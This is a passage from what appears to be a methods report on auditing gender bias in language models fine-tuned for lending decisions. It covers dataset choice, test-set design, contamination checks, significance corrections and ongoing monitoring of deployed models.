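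With enough copies, measures and prompts, some comparisons will look significant by chance. *EQUITRIAGE* allowed for 20 tests between models by requiring a significance level of 0.0025 instead of 0.05. At that level, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,900 applicants in each group instead of about 1,000. Naming a few main comparisons before seeing any results, and labeling the rest exploratory, keeps the required sample smaller. Any pilot should use separate applicants. *EQUITRIAGE* disclosed that one of its hypotheses was revised after results from two models had been seen, so that hypothesis deserves less weight.

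### Which loan records to use

No public dataset suits every part of the experiment.

| Records | Label | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Repayment | None | Too small, with an unreliable sex field |
| Taiwan credit cards | Repayment | Planted bias, calibration | Cardholders only, and public for years |
| US mortgages | Approval | Copying lenders' decisions | No repayment or credit scores in the public files |
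| A lender's own records | Approval and repayment | All the tests | Outsiders can't easily check the results |

The Taiwan records include enough people that a test set of 6,000 could detect a gender gap of about 3.4 points in one model. That test set includes roughly 2,900 women who paid and 1,800 men who paid.

The US mortgage records are the best public source of real lending decisions. Zhang and Chu used 346,848 applications for home-purchase mortgages in California in 2018, and lenders had approved about 90 per cent of them. They excluded fields that depend on the decision, such as the interest rate and the reasons for refusal. Without fine-tuning, the smaller language model ranked these applications poorly, with an area under the curve of 0.65, compared with 0.89 for logistic regression. A base model this weak would be a poor baseline, so a pilot should look for a better base model.

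Applications from a man and a woman together have the label "joint" in the sex field of these records. In one of Zhang and Chu's audits, the largest gap was between joint applications and women's. A study of gender should compare men and women who applied alone, and analyse couples separately.

#### Contamination

A base model's original training data may include the public dataset used for the test. If the model memorised the outcomes, it could look more accurate than it would be with new applicants. Researchers can search the training data of an open model such as OLMo 3 for the test records. With other models, they can supply the first half of a record and see whether the model completes it correctly. Using records published after the developers collected the training data would be safer still. This is possible with US mortgages because new files come out every year.

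Planted labels offer some protection, because the model can't have been trained on them before. But if it has memorized the original labels, it may learn the changed ones less readily, and the experiment would then underestimate how much bias the model would learn from a new lender's data.

#### Realistic and balanced test sets

Many tests of language models use equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. This can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose a model approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay and 30 per cent of those who would default, whatever their gender. On a balanced test set, men and women get the same approval rate, 55 per cent. If 80 per cent of real male applicants and 70 per cent of female applicants would repay, the rates are

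men: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

women: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

The model has a 5-point gap that the balanced test could not detect.

Li and colleagues' results for prompted models on census data fit this explanation. For sex, the average parity gap rose from 0.074 on balanced test sets to 0.162 on realistic ones, but the average equal opportunity difference barely changed (0.093 to 0.089). For race, both measures rose, so the mix of outcomes may not be the only reason results differ between the two kinds of test set.

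A good compromise is to sample equal numbers of men and women but keep the natural mix of outcomes within each sex. Equal numbers make the estimates more precise when one sex is scarce. Overall accuracy and approval rates must then be weighted to reflect the real proportions of men and women.

### Monitoring a model in use

A lender that adopts a tuned model should keep a fixed set of test applications and rerun the model on them after every change. Zhang and Chu extend this advice to changes in hardware, software and numerical precision. If the model's answers on the fixed set stay the same but the gender gap among real applicants grows, the applicants have changed rather than the model.

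In *Check Your Bias!*, a Women's World Banking guide for lenders, Mirpourian, Fu and Kelly recommend tracking approvals and refusals by gender over time, along with the reasons for refusal, the difference between the amounts people request and receive, and later repayment. They audited lenders in India, Mexico and Colombia and found all three "mostly fair". The biases they did find showed up in these additional checks rather than as obvious gender differences. Lenders can see approval gaps immediately, but calibration problems may take years to appear if the loans last that long.

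Repeated testing raises the risk of false alarms. A lender that ran an independent test every month at the 5 per cent level would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if its model treated men and women equally. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) proposes tests for data that arrive over time. These tests check whether a gap exceeds a stated tolerance, rather than whether it is zero, and need only limited access to the model's outputs.

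### What a lender can test that an outsider cannot

An outsider who can submit applications can run a swap test. But to learn whether fine-tuning caused the result, they also need the base model, and a lender may not disclose which one it used. Only the lender, or someone it gives access to, can fine-tune a second copy on records with gender removed and see whether the gender gap shrinks.

Outsiders with loan data can get some evidence about calibration without the lender's risk scores. When the lending platform withheld its score, Coots and colleagues used the interest rate as a stand-in, since it should rise with the lender's estimate of risk. At any given rate, women defaulted less often than men. The researchers suggest that regulators could run the same check, because interest rates and defaults are usually easier to obtain than a lender's scores.

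Refused applicants are harder to study. Mirpourian and colleagues use the records of approved applicants with similar characteristics to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. In one version of the method, a refused woman counts as creditworthy if her predicted chance of default is below 10 per cent, a cut-off the lender can change. The estimate assumes that refused and approved people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to repay, which may be wrong if a loan officer knew something that isn't in the records.

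A lender can avoid that assumption by approving a small random sample of the people its model would refuse and waiting to see who repays. About 400 loans to women would be enough to estimate their repayment rate to within 5 percentage points, and the same number to men would allow a comparison. Some of the loans would default, so the lender might limit the trial to small loans and to applicants just below the cut-off. The lender could also use the repayment records in the next round of fine-tuning, to add examples of women the earlier model would have refused.
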